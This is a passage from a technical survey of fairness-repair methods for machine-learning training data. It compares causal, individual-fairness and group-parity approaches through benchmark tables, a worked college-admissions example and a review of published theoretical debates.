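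Capuchin's repairs often failed this test, mostly because they lost too much utility. The repair that adds and deletes records did not finish on Census-KDD within eight hours, even with 32 parallel processes. OTClean ran out of memory on both Adult and Census-KDD, on a machine with 256 gigabytes of memory. CausalPre repaired Census-KDD in under two minutes and was the only method that consistently produced valid results.

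On Adult, CausalPre's AUC was on average 1.67 percent higher than that of Capuchin's matrix factorisation, with similar or better fairness. On Census-KDD, CausalPre reduced measured discrimination by 77 percent with logistic regression, 69 percent with random forests and 59 percent with neural networks, while utility fell by less than 0.7 percent. More discrimination remained with more powerful classifiers. The CausalPre paper suggests that these classifiers pick up more of the complicated patterns in the data, including accidental ones. On COMPAS, CausalPre did about as well as OTClean, and results varied more because the dataset is small.

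The clearest finding is that CausalPre scales better than earlier methods. In a further test with 60 million artificial records, matrix factorisation ran out of memory at 20 attributes, and the other earlier methods could not finish the smallest case, which had ten attributes. CausalPre handled up to 70 attributes, kept more than 99 percent of the utility and removed over half of the measured discrimination.

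The comparison of utility is harder to interpret. The earlier argument about deletion implies that a repair can predict better than deletion only by helping the classifier cope with limited data or by leaving it some forbidden information. Either counts toward the minimum standard, so some of the extra utility may come from information that also causes some of the remaining discrimination.

CausalPre+ mixes the repaired distribution with the original one. On Adult and Census-KDD, where the sensitive attributes are strongly related to income, even a mixture with 99 percent of the repaired distribution could leave some discrimination in the classifier. On COMPAS, mixtures with between 83 and 95 percent of the repaired distribution worked well.

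CausalPre also tested the earlier methods in altered form. It had to extend Capuchin to handle attributes unrelated to the sensitive one. It ran OTClean both in its original version, which changes the test records, and in a version with Capuchin's independence condition, which does not. The changes were reasonable, but Capuchin's and OTClean's own developers might have made them differently.

### When useful attributes are forbidden or missing

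*Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, from March 2026, tests LatentPre on the same three datasets with random forests and neural networks. The three researchers who designed CausalPre also designed LatentPre and ran its tests. To make the task harder, they moved useful permitted attributes to the forbidden list in some tests, as a cautious user might, and removed such attributes from the table in others. They chose one attribute at random for each of Adult and COMPAS, and six for Census-KDD.

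| | Adult | COMPAS | Census-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes forbidden: fall in discrimination | 80% | 46% | 77% |
| Attributes forbidden: loss of utility | 0.2% | 0.5% | 4.2% |
| Attributes missing: fall in discrimination | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| Attributes missing: loss of utility | 0.4% | 0.3% | 2.6% |

Losses were larger on Census-KDD partly because the researchers removed more attributes. Even there, with attributes forbidden, LatentPre's utility was on average 2.2 percent higher than the best earlier method's. When the researchers left the attribute lists unchanged, LatentPre still had the highest utility in most cases. It took about 43 minutes on Census-KDD, much longer than CausalPre.

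A further experiment on Adult shows where the extra utility comes from. The researchers varied the number of states the hidden attribute could take. With one state, everybody has the same value, so there is effectively no hidden attribute. Adding states raised utility by 14.66 percent when the useful attribute was forbidden but still in the table, and by only 3.68 percent when it was missing. The researchers explain that a forbidden attribute's influence is easier to recover while its column is still there. This fits the earlier objection that LatentPre gains accuracy by letting the classifier use forbidden columns indirectly.

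Choosing the attributes at random also makes the test easier than the cases that motivated the method. A lender forbids postcodes because they reveal race, but an attribute picked at random from the permitted ones may have little to do with race or gender, in which case recovering its influence does little harm. A harder test would forbid the useful attributes most closely related to the sensitive one.

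### Flipping labels for consistency

The main experiments on individual-fairness repair date from 2023. iFlipper's designers compared it with LFR, iFair and PFR, which give people new features instead of new labels. They tuned each method to reach about the same consistency score and then compared accuracy. These are the results on Adult when each person's 20 nearest neighbours count as similar:

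| Method | Logistic regression, consistency 0.94 | Random forest, consistency 0.90 | Neural network, consistency 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iFlipper | 0.844 | 0.851 | 0.848 |
| PFR | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.844 |
| LFR | 0.815 | 0.827 | 0.806 |
| iFair | 0.797 | 0.820 | 0.805 |

iFlipper also came first with all three classifiers when everyone within a fixed distance counted as similar. The size of its lead varies. With logistic regression, it made about 240 fewer mistakes than PFR among 13,566 test records. With neural networks, it made only about 54 fewer, which is close to what chance could produce. Since a classifier that predicts a low income for everyone is right about three quarters of the time, iFair's 0.797 is a poor result.

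The test suited iFlipper because it measured consistency using the same similarity rule that iFlipper used to repair the labels. Of the other three methods, only PFR can use that rule, and LFR's efforts at group parity did not count in the test. iFlipper's designers left two datasets, on bank customers and law students, out of their main experiments because these had fewer individual-fairness problems and so showed less improvement. On German Credit, which had 201 test records, iFlipper's advantage was less clear.

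### Changing only gender and race

Another experiment compared iFlipper with SenSR, a method that changes the training instead of the data. SenSR looks for changes to sensitive information in a person's record that would alter the prediction, and trains the classifier to resist them. The experiment tested the two methods separately and together on the Adult dataset. It also checked whether the prediction for each test record stayed the same after a change to only gender and race, and, separately, after a change to only the entry about the person's spouse.

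| Measure | Neither method | iFlipper | SenSR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Consistency between neighbours | 0.917 | 0.955 | 0.953 | 0.960 |
| Same prediction after changing gender and race | 0.919 | 0.931 | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Same prediction after changing spouse entry | 0.867 | 0.907 | 0.945 | 0.984 |

iFlipper and SenSR had almost equal consistency scores, but changing gender and race altered the prediction in about 7 percent of cases after iFlipper, compared with 1 percent after SenSR. iFlipper reduced the disagreement between neighbours from 8.3 to 4.5 percent, but reduced the direct effect of gender and race only from 8.1 to 6.9 percent.

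The two measures give different results because they compare different pairs of people. The consistency score compares real people who resemble each other, and in many of these pairs both people clearly have low incomes. A classifier can give both people the same prediction in nearly all pairs and still use gender to decide the borderline cases. The other test compares each person with an invented copy who differs only in gender or race, so any change in the prediction is a direct effect of that difference. Of the checks that justifiable fairness requires, this is the one that holds every other attribute fixed.

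Deleting the gender and race columns would raise the agreement after iFlipper from 0.931 to 1, because the classifier could not use them. The spouse entry is harder to deal with because it can also reveal gender, but deleting it may remove useful information. On this test too, SenSR did better than iFlipper, and using both methods gave a much higher score than either alone. The combination lowered accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 0.2 points for iFlipper alone.

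### Comparisons across the three families

The broadest comparison is *Through the Data Management Lens* (Islam, Fariha and colleagues, including Salimi, 2021). It tested 18 versions of 13 methods on three datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. Five of the methods change the data, five change how the classifier is trained, and three adjust its finished predictions. The comparison used four measures of correctness and five of fairness, and covered individual and causal definitions as well as group parity.

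In the experiments, no method was best for every purpose. Changing the data or the training gave more control over the balance between fairness and accuracy but took longer, and data repairs tended to handle data with many attributes poorly. Adjusting predictions afterwards was fast and worked equally well with different classifiers. The results of data repairs varied noticeably with the classifier, as CausalPre's later did on Census-KDD. An organisation that publishes repaired data therefore cannot assume that its own test results will hold for recipients who use a different classifier.

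When Islam and colleagues added errors to the training data, methods that change the data or the training often failed to achieve the intended fairness, while methods that adjust predictions were less affected. Such errors can also affect causal and individual-fairness repair, because wrong entries can put people in the wrong department or match them with the wrong neighbours.

Recent benchmarks are narrower. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) concerns group fairness and introduces FairPrep, a tool for running the same tests on different data repairs, because standard ways to evaluate them were lacking. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) tests reweighing, Feldman and colleagues' repair and LFR on artificial records generated with added noise to protect privacy. All three reduced differences between groups but also lowered performance somewhat. Reweighing gave the most stable improvement,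 and LFR changed the data most aggressively. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* also scores its repairs by differences between groups.

Each family of repairs is mostly tested on its own measure: gaps between groups for parity repairs, the ROD for causal repairs, and consistency between neighbours for individual-fairness repairs. There are exceptions, such as Salimi and colleagues, who also measured gaps between groups and found that Capuchin's repairs on Adult reduced them as a side effect. *CausalPre* describes individual-fairness methods, including iFlipper, as "complementary but orthogonal" and does not test against them. The main results don't show whether iFlipper would lower the ROD on Adult, or whether CausalPre would raise the consistency score.

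### What a fair comparison would need

A sound comparison would need to run every method on the same data, report every measure, and give the methods comparable instructions. Suppose a user thinks that working hours should affect a decision and marital status should not. In causal repair, the user would list working hours, but not marital status, as an admissible attribute. The distance between people used in individual-fairness repair should then include working hours and ignore marital status. If it includes both, the two repairs are based on different moral judgements, and their scores do not show which method works better.

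Experiments should also tune every method with equal effort and apply the same rule about changing new cases, or report results separately for methods that must change them. Every table should include a classifier trained on the original data, one trained after deleting the forbidden columns, and acceptance rates to put the consistency scores in context. Ideally, researchers who did not design any of the methods would run the tests.

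The hardest requirement is a set of labels showing what fair decisions would have been. Researchers could start with labels they accept as fair, add a known bias to the training records, repair the records, train a classifier on them, and test it against the original labels. Accuracy would then measure how well the repair recovers the fair decisions, rather than how closely the classifier follows biased ones.

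The result would still depend on the kind of bias the researchers added. If they rejected a few qualified women at random, most of those women would have accepted neighbours, and iFlipper could restore many of their labels. If they rejected every woman who had taken a career break, iFlipper would correct few labels when its distance measure gave career breaks a large weight. A causal repair with career breaks on the forbidden list would be more likely to remove that bias, so the comparison would need several kinds of added bias.

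## Can group parity, causal fairness and individual fairness hold together?

Suppose that 200 people apply to a college with 50 places, and that the college records each applicant's gender, department and result:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 30 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 40 of 100 |
| Department B | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 10 of 100 |
| Whole college | 32 of 80 (40%) | 18 of 120 (15%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |

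Department B admits 10 percent of each sex, but department A admits half of its male applicants and only a quarter of its female ones. Women also apply more often to B, which rejects most applicants. Both facts contribute to the 25-point gap in admission rates between the sexes.

### One college, three repairs

To reach demographic parity with 50 places, the college must admit 25 percent of each sex, or 20 men and 30 women. Massaging, which swaps the labels of borderline applicants between the groups, would reject 12 of the admitted men and admit 12 of the rejected women, making 24 changes in all. If all the changes fell in department A, it would admit 30 percent of its male applicants and 55 percent of its female ones, reversing the discrimination there.

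A causal repair with department as the only admissible attribute makes admission independent of gender within each department. If department A keeps its 40 places, it must admit 24 men and 16 women, which takes 12 changes, while department B needs no changes. The college as a whole then admits 32.5 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women.

Three quarters of the men but only one third of the women applied to A, and this accounts for the remaining gap:

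gap = (3/4 − 1/3) × (40% − 10%) = 12.5 points

When each department admits men and women at the same rate, group parity holds only if men and women apply to the departments in the same proportions or both departments have the same admission rate. Repairing the labels cannot change where people applied, so it would have to set both departments' rates to 25 percent. That takes 30 changes and removes the influence of department, which the user had declared legitimate.

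Suppose first that an individual-fairness repair measures the distance between applicants only by their department, and that the user allows no violations. Everyone in a department must then have the same label, and choosing the more common one changes the fewest labels. Since both departments reject most applicants, the repair rejects all 50 people whom the college had admitted. The result satisfies all three aims but is useless because every applicant is rejected.

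Now add a test score to the records:

| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A, high score | 24 of 24 | 10 of 16 |
| A, low score | 6 of 36 | 0 of 24 |
| B, high score | 2 of 2 | 8 of 8 |
| B, low score | 0 of 18 | 0 of 72 |

If people count as similar when they share a department and a score, the repair admits the six high-scoring women A rejected and rejects the six low-scoring men A admitted. These 12 changes give the same totals as the causal repair.

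| Repair | Label changes | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 15% |
| Parity | 24 | 25% | 25% |
| Causal, department admissible | 12 | 32.5% | 20% |
| Causal and parity together | 30 | 25% | 25% |
| Neighbours, by department | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Neighbours, by department and score | 12 | 32.5% | 20% |

The totals match because 40 percent of each sex in A have a high score. Suppose instead that A's high scorers were exactly the 30 men and 10 women it admitted. The neighbour repair would then change nothing, while the causal repair would admit 24 men and 16 women. The results would differ because the user of the neighbour repair thinks the score should count and the user of the causal repair does not. If the second user also declared the score admissible, the causal repair would change nothing either.

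Two repairs can produce the same totals and still assign different labels. Independent coupling gives everyone with the same admissible attributes the same admission rate. When department and score are both admissible, it leaves A's high scorers with an 85 percent chance of admission and A's low scorers with a 10 percent chance. The neighbour repair changes these chances to 100 percent and zero.

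The causal repair also assumes that nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of department and the result. Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, recount that the statistician William Kruskal raised this objection to the original analysis. They test for discrimination while allowing for such a hidden cause, using inequalities that Judea Pearl devised for a related problem. For each department, they calculate the percentage of all male applicants to the university who applied there and were admitted, calculate the same percentage for women, and keep the larger. They do the same for those who applied there and were rejected. If the two figures add up to more than 100 percent, a hidden cause alone cannot explain the data.

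In the invented college, the sums are 75 percent for A and 67 percent for B. The table could therefore come from a college that never discriminates, where many of the women who would have got into A applied to B instead. In that case, the causal repair's 12 changes would not correct any discrimination.

### When the distance and the list agree

A distance can encode a list of admissible attributes. Let it be zero between any two people who have the same admissible attributes, whatever their gender or hobbies. A distance in the strict mathematical sense is zero only between a thing and itself, but Dwork and colleagues explicitly do not require this. Their condition limits the difference between two people's chances to a multiple of the distance between them, so for two such people x and y

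| M(x) − M(y) | ≤ L × 0 = 0

The chance of a favourable decision is therefore some function g(a) of the admissible attributes a alone. If an intervention fixes those attributes, with or without others, and then changes the sensitive attribute, the chance remains g(a), as justifiable fairness requires. Neither this argument nor the guarantee for Capuchin's repairs requires a causal graph.

Repairing the labels can achieve the same thing. If everyone with the same admissible attributes has the same label, the data meet Capuchin's condition, and a classifier that fits them closely is justifiably fair. iFlipper guarantees this only if the user allows no violations and the similarity matrix connects everyone with the same admissible attributes, directly or through a chain. If the matrix links each person only to their 20 nearest neighbours, 100 people with identical admissible attributes may fall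 into separate clusters with different labels.

The converse fails for people who are close but not identical. Suppose that a test score is the only admissible attribute, and that a university gives a scholarship to everyone with at least 70 points. Changing an applicant's gender while holding the score fixed does not change the decision, so the rule is justifiably fair. But an applicant with 69 points has no chance of a scholarship, while one with 70 is certain to get it. If one point is a distance of 0.01 and L is 1, Dwork's condition allows their chances to differ by at most one percentage point. Justifiable fairness does not limit how much the decision can change from one score to the next, so it would also allow a rule that gave scholarships only to applicants with even scores.

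The distance is also stricter about attributes unrelated to gender. A university can use an essay score that gender does not affect and still be justifiably fair. But two applicants with equal test scores are at distance zero, so the university cannot treat them differently because of their essays unless the user includes essay scores in the distance.

Other researchers similarly connect individual fairness with counterfactuals. *Causal Fair Metric* (2023) requires a distance of zero between a person and that person's counterfactual. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) treats equal predictions for such a pair as a special case of Dwork's condition. However, its counterfactual changes only the sensitive attribute, while that of Kusner and colleagues also changes whatever the attribute affects. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) suggests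 using a similar real person from the other group in place of the counterfactual. It notes that Dwork's condition is still broader because it applies to every pair of people, not just the closest pairs.

### How large can the gap between groups be?

A classifier that treats similar people similarly may still accept one group more often. Dwork and colleagues prove a limit on the gap, using the earthmover distance between the groups. Imagine each group as a pile of earth spread over the possible kinds of people. The earthmover distance is the lowest average distance over which one must carry the earth to turn one pile into the other. If h(x, y) is the share carried from x to y,

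d_EM = min Σ h(x, y) × d(x, y)

where h must start from the first group's distribution and end at the second's. With L = 1, every classifier that meets Dwork's condition satisfies

| P(O = 1 | S = 0) − P(O = 1 | S = 1) | ≤ d_EM

The limit holds because, when men are matched with women according to h, the chances of each matched man and woman differ by at most the distance between them. The average chances of men and women therefore differ by at most the average distance between matched pairs. Dwork and colleagues also prove that if no two people are more than 1 apart, some classifier that meets the condition has a gap of exactly d_EM, so the limit can't be tightened without more information about the classifier.

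In the invented college, suppose the distance between applicants is 0.3 if they apply to different departments and zero if they apply to the same one. To make the men's applications match the women's, 5/12 of the men would have to move from A to B, so the earthmover distance is 5/12 × 0.3 = 0.125. The gap after the causal repair was 12.5 points, the most the theorem allows.

If the groups are far apart, enforcing parity as well can leave very few options. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority whose members nearly all have low credit scores, and a majority in which an equal number of people have similar scores and the rest have high ones. Parity requires the lender to treat the minority like the average member of the majority. Dwork's condition then extends that treatment to the majority's low scorers, so parity requires it for the high scorers too. Dwork and colleagues write that "the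 space essentially collapses", and everyone gets the same offer. The same thing happened at the invented college when both departments had to admit 25 percent.

Their solution, which they call fair affirmative action, keeps parity and applies the condition within each group but not between groups. It matches each member of the disadvantaged group to a mixture of people in the other group, keeping the total distance as low as possible, and gives each member the average chance of their mixture. Suppose the college gives men a 40 percent chance in A and 10 percent in B. With a distance of 0.3 between departments, the method gives women a 38.5 percent chance in A and 29.5 percent in B. Both sexes then have an overall rate of 32.5 percent, which takes 65 places. But a woman who applies to B has almost three times the chance of a man who applies there, although the distance between them is zero.

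Dwork and colleagues also consider changing the distance measure so that the strongest members of each group count as similar. Whether this corrects the measure or distorts it depends on why the groups' records differ.

### Is the conflict about measures or about beliefs?

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities on which a decision should rest from the records that stand in for them. A college may care about applicants' perseverance but have only the results of a questionnaire. They then describe two beliefs about the relation between qualities and records:

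- "What you see is what you get": people's records differ about as much as their real qualities do.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of real qualities, or the college should proceed as if they did.

Under the first belief, treating people with similar records alike also treats people who are truly similar alike. Parity would be unfair because it would give members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than they merit. Under the second belief, parity prevents discrimination, while individual fairness applied to the records carries the records' bias into the decisions. Friedler and colleagues conclude that a designer has to choose a belief before choosing a method.

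The two beliefs can both be true. The groups' records would then be nearly alike, and by the earthmover theorem individual fairness would imply near-parity. The definitions also allow for cases where both beliefs are false. For example, one group's test scores might be 10 points lower on average, with 4 points reflecting a real difference and 6 coming from a biased test. Using the raw scores would leave the bias in place, while parity would correct for more than the bias.

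Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, agrees that beliefs about the data matter most, but denies that each belief belongs to one family of measures. Either family has a version for either belief:

| Why the groups' records differ | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | distance between raw records | equal calibration |
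| Unjust structures | distance adjusted for group | demographic parity |

Equal calibration means that a predicted chance is equally reliable for both groups. For example, among people given a 70 percent chance of success, 70 percent of each group succeed. Binns's adjusted distance works like the one in Fleisher's SAT example. Suppose it adds 100 points to one group's scores to account for adversity. An applicant from that group who is admitted with 1500 points then has an adjusted score of 1600, so a rejected applicant from the advantaged group with 1550 can claim to be better qualified only by disputing the adjustment.

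Friedler and colleagues reach a more pessimistic conclusion mainly because their version of individual fairness measures the distance between people from their records as they stand. If that distance can be adjusted, people who believe the records are biased can also use individual fairness.

Binns is right that the principles need not conflict, but two measures in the same row of the table can still require different decisions. In the row on unjust structures, for example, adding 100 points makes the groups' averages equal. But if the advantaged group's scores are more spread out, it will still have more people at the top, so a selective college that used the adjusted scores would fail demographic parity.

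The same can happen in the row on personal choices. Suppose a lender predicts a 70 percent chance of repayment for every woman, the women's average, but predicts 90 or 50 percent for each man depending on his record. These predictions can be perfectly calibrated for both sexes, yet a woman with a good record gets 70 percent while a man with the same record gets 90. So people who agree about what causes a gap still have to choose a measure.

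Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to remove the conflict by repairing the data. They aim for data from a fictitious world in which the sensitive attribute doesn't affect the outcome, either directly or through other attributes. In that world, groups have equal rates of favourable outcomes, so demographic parity and equalised odds can both hold, and people who would be equal there get equal treatment. In the college example, women there would choose departments as men do. If the departments kept their admission rates of 40 and 10 percent, the overall rate would be 32.5 percent for both sexes.

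This works because it treats every effect of gender as something to remove. Leininger and colleagues say one can justify equal rates by presuming that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. They also mention a version that permits some effects. If a user chose that version and allowed gender to influence the choice of department, the 12.5-point gap would return.

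### Does counterfactual fairness amount to parity?

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness, which considers whether a prediction would change if a person's group were different, achieves little more than equal rates of positive predictions across groups. The equivalence rests on two theorems, one for each direction. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) repeats it as an established result.

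By the first theorem, counterfactual fairness implies group parity if people's unrecorded background causes are independent of the sensitive attribute. If no man's chances would change had he been a woman, men's average chance equals the average they would have had as women. Since men and women have the same distribution of background causes, this hypothetical average equals women's actual average.

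The proof is sound, but the assumption can fail. In the earlier example, the sensitive attribute is a criminal record, half of all applicants are men, and 99 percent of men but only 1 percent of women have a record. If an employer ignores records and hires 20 percent of men and 5 percent of women, giving somebody a record or removing it would change no decision, so the employer is counterfactually fair with respect to records. Yet the employer hires 19.9 percent of people with a record and 5.2 percent of people without one. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, Silva (2024), one of the four researchers who introduced counterfactual fairness, accepts the theorem for a simple causal graph but points out that it does not carry over to other graphs, or to versions of counterfactual fairness that permit some causal paths.

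In the second theorem, Rosenblatt and Witter derive counterfactual fairness from parity. They take any predictor that satisfies parity and define the hidden background cause as its output. In that causal model, changing a person's group does not change the hidden cause, so the prediction stays the same.

This changes no decisions, and nearly any predictor would pass. Dwork and colleagues warn of a firm that deliberately selects unqualified members of a minority to justify discriminating against that minority later. If the firm selects equal shares of both groups, the theorem gives a causal model in which its selection is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and that parity is not enough when somebody else has specified it. But their model describes only the predictor, although a causal model is supposed to describe how people's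 records came about.

Silva gives a counterexample in which the causal graph is as simple as possible. Group membership affects a score, and the predictor standardises the score by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both groups then have the same distribution of predictions, so parity holds. Suppose that scores in both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a woman scores 1. Had she been a man, her score would follow a normal distribution with

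mean = ρ and variance = 1 − ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between the scores that the same person would get as a woman and as a man. Only if ρ is 1 would her prediction be sure to stay the same. With ρ = 0.5, it would on average fall by half. No experiment can measure ρ, because nobody takes the test as both. The same predictor may therefore be counterfactually fair or unfair, with no difference in the data.

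Silva wins this part of the argument. What survives is a narrower link, which *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) states precisely. It assumes that one can recover a background variable V from a person's features and group, and that other disturbances, such as a noisy neighbour on the day of some homework, are drawn afresh in the counterfactual. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to

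O ⊥ S | V

This has the same form as conditional statistical parity, with V in place of the legitimate factors. If V is also independent of S, overall parity follows. Justifying the choice of V is the hard part.

Parity can still help check a causal model. Kusner and colleagues noted that if their equations are right and recover the background causes exactly, the resulting predictor must satisfy parity, which can be tested on data. Rosenblatt and Witter ran this test on the law school data. Predictions from the estimated hidden "knowledge" showed no detectable difference between groups defined by race and sex. Predictions from the remainders, which rest on the strongest assumptions, differed between groups by far more than chance would explain. Rosenblatt and Witter count this against the methods for achieving counterfactual fairness. Silva replies that a badly specified model is not evidence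 about the definition itself. The result does suggest that the equations for the law students were wrong.

### What causal constraints can cost

Even a correct causal model may lead to decisions that nobody wants. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, consider a college with limited places whose stakeholders all value both graduates and diversity, though in different proportions. The value of admitting an applicant with record x is

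u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if from the target group, otherwise 0)

Each stakeholder has their own non-negative λ. A policy is strongly dominated if another policy that uses no more places is better for every stakeholder. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that policies satisfying counterfactual or path-specific fairness are strongly dominated for all but very special distributions of applicants. In their simulation of 100,000 applicants, the best policy under each causal definition produced fewer graduates and less diversity than an available alternative.

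Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability. Suppose the college sees only race and test score, and any applicant could have had any score if her race had been different. If the applicant with the highest chance of admission has a 60 percent chance, counterfactual fairness requires the average chance over all her possible counterfactual records to be 60 percent too. None of those chances can exceed 60 percent, so all of them must equal it. Everyone in the other group therefore has a 60 percent chance, and the same reasoning in reverse shows that everyone in her own group does too.

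This argument depends on uncertainty about the counterfactual score. If belonging to one group lowered every score by exactly 50 points, a cutoff 50 points lower for that group would be counterfactually fair, and the college could still select by ability. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such uniform effects unlikely in practice. They also show that the permitted policies can be odd. If the college also records age, and race does not affect age, the college may select by age but not by test score.

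The result about dominated policies has limits too. It assumes that the value of applicants varies continuously, so it does not directly cover a table with a few departments and two levels of score, where many applicants tie. It also judges policies only by graduates and diversity, so its stakeholders do not include anyone who objects to treating applicants of different races differently, whatever the results. Such a person would reject the model's efficient policies, which generally set a separate cutoff for each group.

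Nilforoshan and colleagues study five definitions of fairness, but justifiable fairness is not one of them. In their example, it would let the college use a single cutoff for both groups if the test score is admissible. Suppose that applicants from the target group graduate more often than others with the same score, perhaps because they earned it with fewer opportunities. Slightly lowering their cutoff and raising the other group's would then produce more graduates and more diversity, so the single cutoff is dominated. If they instead graduate less often, the same change would add diversity but lose graduates, so the stakeholders would disagree about it and the single cutoff would not be dominated.
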